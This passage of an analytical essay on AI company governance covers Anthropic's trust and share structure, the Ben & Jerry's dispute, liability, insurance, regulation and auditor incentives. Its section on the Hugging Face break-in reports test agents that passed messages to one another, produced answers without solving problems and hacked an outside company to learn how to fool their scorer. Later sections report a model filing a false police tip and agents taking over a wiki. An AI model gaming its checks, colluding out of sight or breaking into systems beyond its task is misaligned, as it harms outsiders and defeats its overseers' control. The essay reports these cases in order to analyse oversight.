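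The Class F share cannot be diluted by issuing new stock, and the founders keep its votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them could decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes.

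After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Investors would then need several years to replace all the directors they elect. The Trust's power to choose the majority of directors does not expire.

This structure blocks the kind of takeover described in Hart and Zingales's theory, because a bidder cannot win control by buying out small shareholders. It does not necessarily hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, among American technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because strong companies can more easily persuade investors to accept shares with weaker voting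 rights.

But special shares do not protect Anthropic from pressure by its suppliers. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If a delayed model caused Anthropic to miss a target, it might lose money it needs for chips, regardless of who elected its board.

### Who can overrule the trustees?

Anthropic has never given its trustees complete protection from shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic said it included these provisions because the arrangement was experimental.

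Outsiders could not at first check the terms on which shareholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a low enough voting threshold, or one that a few large investors could meet, would leave the Trust with little real power. In October 2026 loops searched the company's charter, found no override rule, and inferred that it had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The terms were still secret on October 22, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article. Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus on October 26.

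Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, whereas earlier accounts gave that power to a supermajority of investors. His summary does not give the size of the vote required, so it does not show how much employee support the founders need. In decisions that follow the general voting rule, public investors cannot reach even a simple majority against the founders.

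If Mowshowitz is right, the company's leaders and employees can together overrule the body that is supposed to check them. Both groups are among the superstakeholders that the *Harvard Law Review* chapter warned about. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offering price, so a 10% fall in the share price would reduce the value of each founder's stake by about $2 billion. Charities would bear most of that loss, because the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

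Employees might still use their power to protect the Trust. Many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and investors alone would have had less reason to accept a costly delay. But the employees' special shares may favour people who stay loyal to the company, since anyone who leaves for a competitor loses theirs. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board.

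### Developers without a guardian

Other leading developers rely on their owners' judgment. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% at Meta. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024.

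During OpenAI's crisis, Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati briefly replaced him. Gioino notes that both later left to found AI companies that, unlike OpenAI, had no mission guardian.

Controlling founders can resist investors as well as any trust can, but nobody can make them use that power for safety. Yet Google DeepMind adopted a safety framework within months of OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o while its non-profit controlled the company. Comparing so few companies cannot show whether guardians make developers safer.

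### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, warn that mission guardians may do too much, whereas critics usually worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for the risk that guardians who answer to nobody and gain nothing from success can both harm investors and set back their own cause.

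In 2000 Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a company known for its progressive politics. The sale agreement created a board of independent directors who chose their own successors. They could override Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades, the two sides settled their conflicts in private.

In July 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents of the decision boycotted Unilever, and several American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever securities from their pension funds. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

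In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors' decision to stop those sales had led to an arrangement they could no longer end. Unilever separated from its whole ice cream business in 2025.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the attempt to dismiss Altman put investors' money at risk and prominent safety researchers later left, some to start competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the directors' attempt seemed to have made OpenAI less safe overall, though he said he was not accusing them of being bad people or of having done the wrong thing.

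Fried and Reiter's main reason for optimism about Anthropic is the power of a supermajority of investors to end the Trust, which they call a "kill switch". They argue that trustees who know they can lose their power will try to persuade the company to accept moderate costs and will back down before the costs become extreme. They acknowledge that the switch also makes it harder for the trustees to achieve their mission. They published in May 2026, so their argument rests on the older arrangement, in which investors held the switch.

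### Did the guardians really defeat themselves?

Fried and Reiter draw their evidence from three companies, two of which had a crisis. Even if these were a random sample of many similar companies, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of crises would run from about 9% to 99%. And the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for about twenty years before its guardians and owner fell out in public.

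Foundations control many other companies, and research on these, mostly in Europe, has found them relatively successful financially. Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey because their controlling foundations' aims fit well with investors' interests, and Bosch and Patagonia because they have no outside investors seeking a return. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of severe conflicts, but they mean the paper cannot show how often guardians in general cause trouble.

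The size of Unilever's loss is also uncertain. Three days after the announcement about Israel, Unilever warned that rising costs would hold back its profit margin, and its shares fell sharply. They fell again in January 2022, when investors learned of its £50 billion bid for a healthcare business. Both falls came during the six months in which the shares lost more than a fifth of their value, so the ice cream dispute can explain only part of that decline. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

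*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the failure at Ben & Jerry's on an unchecked parent company. On this view, the guardians had too little power: they could announce that a licence would end, but Unilever controlled the operations and could still give the licensee what it needed. Fried and Reiter would reply that more powerful guardians could have done investors even more damage. Both readings suggest that it is dangerous to split control without deciding in advance who has the final say.

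To judge the effect of the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman, we would need to know what would have happened if it had kept him. Several safety-minded researchers had already left to found Anthropic in 2021, well before the firing. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". If commercial pressure was already driving such people away, some would have left anyway. The board might also have won more support from staff if it had explained its reasons, in which case it failed partly because of how it handled the firing.

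OpenAI's directors in 2023 and Ben & Jerry's directors were less secure than Fried and Reiter's term "fully insulated" suggests. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced most of its directors out within days, and Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's board within a year. A formal power of removal may therefore change less than it appears to. Its main effect is that everyone knows beforehand who can overrule the guardians and how, which could prevent a fight that endangers the whole company.

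### When a guardian can lose its power

An example with invented figures shows the drawback of making a guardian removable. A trust believes that three planned products are dangerous and can block any of them. It is right about two and wrong about the third. Those with the power to remove the trustees will do so if a decision costs the company more than $5 billion.

| Product | Benefit to the company | Harm to other people |
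|---|---|---|
| Small update | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Flagship model | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Medical assistant | $8 billion | None |

Trustees who want to keep their positions block only the small update, which leaves society $2 billion better off than if the company released everything. Trustees whom nobody can remove block all three products, which leaves society $24 billion better off. Blocking the update gains $2 billion and blocking the flagship model gains $30 billion, but blocking the medical assistant loses $8 billion. The removable trustees allow the flagship model, the most dangerous product, because it is also the most profitable.

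But if the flagship model would do only $12 billion of harm, the secure trustees would leave society $4 billion worse off, while the removable ones would still leave it $2 billion better off. Being able to remove guardians therefore helps when they often make expensive mistakes, and does harm when they are usually right about the largest dangers. Nobody has enough experience of AI guardians to know which is more likely.

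It also matters who holds the power. Investors would probably object to any decision that cost them enough money. Founders might accept a large loss they thought necessary for safety, but they might also remove trustees over a disagreement unrelated to money. Under the arrangement Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic's trustees have more protection from investors than Fried and Reiter assumed, and less from the company's own leaders.

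Even a strong guardian may not help much if the company's rivals have none. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take up any profitable opportunity that a company with one gives up. The lone careful company in the two-company race faces the same problem. Fried and Reiter conclude that regulators should not count on companies to install guardians voluntarily.

### Influence that leaves no record

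A guardian can be effective without blocking anything. If managers know that the trustees would object to selling a dangerous model to a certain buyer, they may never propose the sale. A powerless trust would also have no vetoes on record, because its members would have given up trying, so an outsider cannot tell an effective trust from a powerless one by counting vetoes. During the two quiet decades at Ben & Jerry's, Unilever may have made many concessions that the public never heard about.

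The Trust might have been expected to resist Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise in February 2026, but the change went ahead. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons, or won something in return, such as the regular Risk Reports. They may also have objected and lost, since their directors did not have a majority at the time. Each explanation would lead to a different judgment of the Trust, and the decision is consistent with all three.

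The trustees could make their influence easier to judge through the commentary they already contribute to Anthropic's yearly report. They could state how many major decisions the company told them about in advance, how often they asked for changes and how often the company agreed. They could also disclose how long any of their board seats had been empty, without revealing commercial secrets.

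## Liability, insurance, outside evaluators and protected dissent

A mission guardian works from inside a company. Courts, insurers, regulators, outside evaluators and employees who speak up can also change a company's decisions by making bad ones expensive or public.

### Making a company pay for the damage

The most direct remedy for an externality is to make the company pay for the harm. In the release-or-test example, the tests cost $200 million and cut the chance of a $50 billion failure by one percentage point. The company would run them only if it bore more than $20 billion of the loss. If the victims could recover their full losses, it would run the tests.

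But a company cannot lose more than it has. If everything it owns is worth $15 billion and a court awards the victims $50 billion, the company goes bankrupt after paying $15 billion. Testing is then worth only $150 million to it, so it releases the model. Raising the award to $500 billion would not change that decision. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

A rich company may also avoid much of the cost. Victims have to show that its model caused the harm and, under the usual rule of negligence, that the company was careless. If they succeeded 30% of the time, a company able to pay the full $50 billion would expect to pay $15 billion, and would again skip the tests. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with others in its industry, so a developer could defend a short test by showing that its rivals' tests were just as short. Strict liability removes that defence, because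 the company pays for harm however careful it was.

Victims cannot always sue the company that harmed them. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s often fell ill decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. A large enough AI catastrophe could leave no working courts, or no victims alive to use them, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no reason to prevent a catastrophe that large.

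In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed charging developers for such catastrophes in advance, by adding to the damages they pay for smaller accidents. Suppose a fault causes a $1 billion accident a hundred times as often as a $500 billion catastrophe. A court would add a hundredth of $500 billion, or $5 billion, to the damages for each smaller accident, so the developer would pay $6 billion. This works only if small accidents come first and a court can estimate how often they turn into large ones. There is no reliable data for that estimate.

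### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurers could also make careless developers pay for future risks sooner, by charging them higher premiums each year. But insurance can make people less careful because somebody else pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research.

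The table applies the idea to the company with $15 billion. A fair premium is the chance of a failure multiplied by the amount insured, so a $20 billion policy would cost $400 million at a 2% chance of failure and $200 million at 1%.

| Insurance | Value of testing to the company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | Release |
| $2 billion of cover, with a lower premium for testing | $170 million | Release |
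| $20 billion of cover, with a lower premium for testing | $350 million | Test |
| $20 billion of cover, with the same premium either way | $150 million | Release |

A judgment-proof company has no reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on other people. The law has to require it. The economist Judson Boomhower found that when Texas made oil and gas producers buy cover for environmental damage, about 6% of them left the market at once. Those that left were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records, and pollution problems fell sharply afterwards.

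According to Trout, insurers do most to prevent accidents under these conditions:

- They cover a few large customers, so it is worth inspecting each one.
- One claim could cost them so much that they have to study the danger beforehand instead of waiting for claims to come in.
- They specialise in one industry, or are mutuals, which means that their customers own them.
- They have little competition, so rivals cannot copy their safety research and undercut their prices.
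- The law is clear about who is liable. Otherwise it may be cheaper to help customers win lawsuits than to help them avoid accidents. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings confidential.

Nuclear power meets most of them. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect plants and adjusts its premiums based on what they find. But it was already insuring operators when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The operators then set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and later a mutual insurer that accepts only the institute's members.

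Frontier AI has problems that insurers could help with, including a race for customers, founders who tend to be overconfident, and safety research that benefits rivals, but it lacks most of the conditions insurers would need to help. Existing policies almost always exclude nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. He expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

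Trout proposes that governments require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes, and forbid them to use their own subsidiaries as insurers. The developers could form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government would make insurance companies cover them jointly.

As the second row of the table shows, a $2 billion policy adds only $20 million to the value of testing, far too little to change the decision. The plan would therefore have to rely on the insurer's other powers, such as inspecting developers, refusing to cover those that skip certain tests, and paying for research that all developers share.

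Trout was surprised to conclude that developers' inability to pay damages was not the main problem. He asked whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and found that Google and Microsoft clearly could. He was unsure about Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, but it has since raised enough money to pay. A catastrophe that cost $2 trillion would still bankrupt most developers, and commercial insurance would cover only a small fraction of it. Trout has suggested that the government insure developers against dangers on that scale and charge them premiums, which would work much like Pigou's tax.

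It is also unclear whether anyone can price the danger. Insurers have coped fairly well with known dangers whose odds are uncertain, such as nuclear accidents, but the September 11 attacks and the pandemic shutdowns, which they had not imagined, caused ruinous losses. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout replies that premiums based on a company's size and customers would at least discourage it from expanding too fast. As the last row of the table shows, that effect is much weaker than the effect of rewarding careful tests.

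### Rules that bind every developer

A rule that applies to all developers removes a careful developer's fear of losing to a careless one. In the two-company race, a company gains 6.2 by going fast, whatever its rival does. A fine slightly above that would make both companies careful, and each would then expect to gain 39 instead of losing 5. If the regulator caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 12.4. Neither company would have to trust the other's promises, but the rule would not restrain competitors in countries that have not adopted it.

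California, New York and the European Union (EU) already have rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's AI Act is binding, and signing the EU's voluntary code of practice is the easiest way to show compliance with it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
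| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework | Adopt a safety framework and send regulators a report on each model |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Not required | Required, with exceptions |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
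| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Fines possible from August 2026 |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The European fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be about $2 billion, and it is the only fine large enough to outweigh a delay that costs $200 million.

Both state laws let each developer write its own framework and then penalise the developer for breaking its promises. This makes the promises more believable but also gives developers a reason to promise less.

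Three federal proposals would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much they demand:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
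- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

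### How a weak rule can backfire

A safety rule can make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist, such as a medical software firm, that adapts it for sale. The developer invests in safety first. The specialist then sees how safe the system is and decides how much more safety to add. The two companies share the revenue.

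In this invented example, each unit of safety brings in $20 million, which two companies split equally. A company that adds x units spends $x² million. Without rules, each company adds 5 units, because a sixth would cost it $11 million and earn it only $10 million.

| Minimum set by the regulator | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
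| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $75 million | $75 million |
| 9 units in the finished product, with only the specialist responsible | 0 | 9 | 9 | $90 million | $9 million |
| 8 units from the developer | 8 | 5 | 13 | $66 million | $105 million |
| 10 units from the developer and 20 in the finished product | 10 | 10 | 20 | $100 million | $100 million |

In the second row, the rule backfires, and the product ends up less safe than it was without one. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 9 units or leave the market, so it stops investing in safety and leaves all of that work to the specialist. The specialist stays because it still makes a small profit.

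In the model by Laufer and colleagues, this happens only when the required level is no higher than what the companies would have reached anyway. It never happens when the rule covers the developer alone. Strong enough rules for both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row. Neither company would add 10 units voluntarily, because it would pay the full cost and collect only half the revenue, but each can afford to when the law guarantees that the other will too.

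The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and that buyers pay for it, so it leaves out harm to third parties. California and New York avoid the trap by regulating developers. A government that set modest standards only for the hospitals and banks that use AI could fall into it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 8, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems, some of which were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they left one another messages through a shared store of software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for METR, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more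 than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any problem without solving it. Their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained this way. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer never ran the check that the agents were trying to evade.

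Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

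OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. So OpenAI had suitable tools but had not applied them to this research. There was an innocent reason for some of the difference in safeguards, since researchers cannot measure how well a model hacks if a safeguard stops it. But the difference also fits the incentives, because customers complain when a product misbehaves, whereas an accident during testing harms outsiders who are not customers. Seven months earlier, Trout had used nearly the same case, a model that commits cybercrimes during testing, as an example of where the market provides too little discipline.

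### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices instead of the planned two. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI asked them back twice and gave them more data. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited the investigators to studying what the agents did in the days around the attack, which excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

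The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, argued that nobody in another industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time.

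That goes too far, since the report embarrassed OpenAI. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz found the report far more alarming than OpenAI's account, which he thought showed little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. METR could not address those subjects either, because they were outside its scope. The public therefore learned much more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face than about why OpenAI failed to notice.

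METR also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and in October reported gaps in it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers misbehaved. METR wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

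### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Less than three weeks earlier, Sam Altman had promised to give outside evaluators more access.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had written. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes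 that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said she was told that she had opened an executive's email, but that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In their letter, the three warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and might become an excuse to limit METR's access.

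Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to control some information, because details of its computer systems could help an attacker. *Bloomberg* reported that some of the disputed information concerned the design of those systems. An employee may also have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. An employee who finds a fault and is unsure what they may tell an evaluator can stay silent without personal risk, or speak and risk losing their job and valuable shares. OpenAI could reduce that risk without revealing its secrets by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and by giving anyone it dismisses a written reason.

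### What the law protects

California protects employees who tell the government or a manager about suspected violations of the law. SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and tell them each month what has been done in response.

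Neither protection covers a warning to an outside safety group or a journalist. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who knew of no law protecting such a disclosure and thought there probably should not be one. A company could hardly keep any secret if every employee could choose whom to tell. But a government office can act on a warning only if its staff understand the technology, and many of the people with that knowledge work for outside evaluators. A law could protect disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators who have agreed to keep trade secrets.

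SB 53's special protection also excludes contractors, as well as employees whose jobs have nothing to do with serious risks. The EU's whistleblower rules do cover contractors, and they protect people who go public in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger. Since Anthropic's listing, federal law has also protected its staff if they report that the company misled its shareholders, but this protection doesn't cover reports of danger that involve no fraud.

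Companies can also discourage criticism with money. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had threatened to cancel the shares of departing employees who would not sign a promise never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the practice within days.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Anthropic has also been slow to report an incident. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for its internal tests. Nolan notes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers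 did.

SB 53 would probably not have required a report on the false tip, because most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A company with no duty to report has a reason to stay quiet because, as Anthropic told its investors, disclosure can bring closer scrutiny.

American aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in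 1976.

NASA removes the names from each report before sharing it. If the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way, it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. This waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with another violation in the past five years cannot use it.

Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, and there is a 5% chance that the FAA will notice and impose a suspension that costs the pilot $20,000. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $1,000. If reporting the mistake led to punishment, it would cost the pilot the full $20,000. With the waiver, reporting costs nothing and removes the $1,000 expected cost, so the pilot is better off reporting.

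Protection of this kind clearly increases reporting. When Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting in 2001, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. It is harder to show that reporting prevents crashes, because although flying has become far safer since the 1970s, engines, warning systems and training have improved too. The NASA scheme did not stop Boeing from playing down MCAS, because pilots did not know the system existed and so could not report it.

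AI companies would be harder to protect than pilots. The FAA can waive a fine, but no regulator can protect a company from losing customers or from a fall in its share price. Removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Aviation also handles near misses separately from accidents, which an independent board investigates and reports on publicly. An AI scheme could likewise keep faults confidential if the developer caught them in time, but require the developer to immediately tell any outsiders who were affected. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to contact the Philadelphia police as soon as it found the tip.

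### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on credit rating agencies to judge whether a bond was safe. The banks that sold the bonds paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the crisis.

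Part of this was honest error, because the agencies assumed in their models that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. But there is separate evidence that who pays for ratings affects them. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did, and that the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974.

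An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing who pays auditors can help. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and made random checks on their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show how much each one mattered.

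METR avoids the rating agencies' main problem by refusing payment from developers, but it depends on them for access. A developer that dislikes a report can invite another evaluator next time, or none, much as a bank could choose another rating agency. METR's footnote shows that its researchers felt this pressure. A legal right of access, which evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have, would remove it.

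The White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If each developer may choose, pay and dismiss its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in the bond market. The task force could instead collect the fees in a common fund and assign the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because there are so few qualified auditors, but a fixed term would at least stop a developer from replacing an auditor that had found something wrong.
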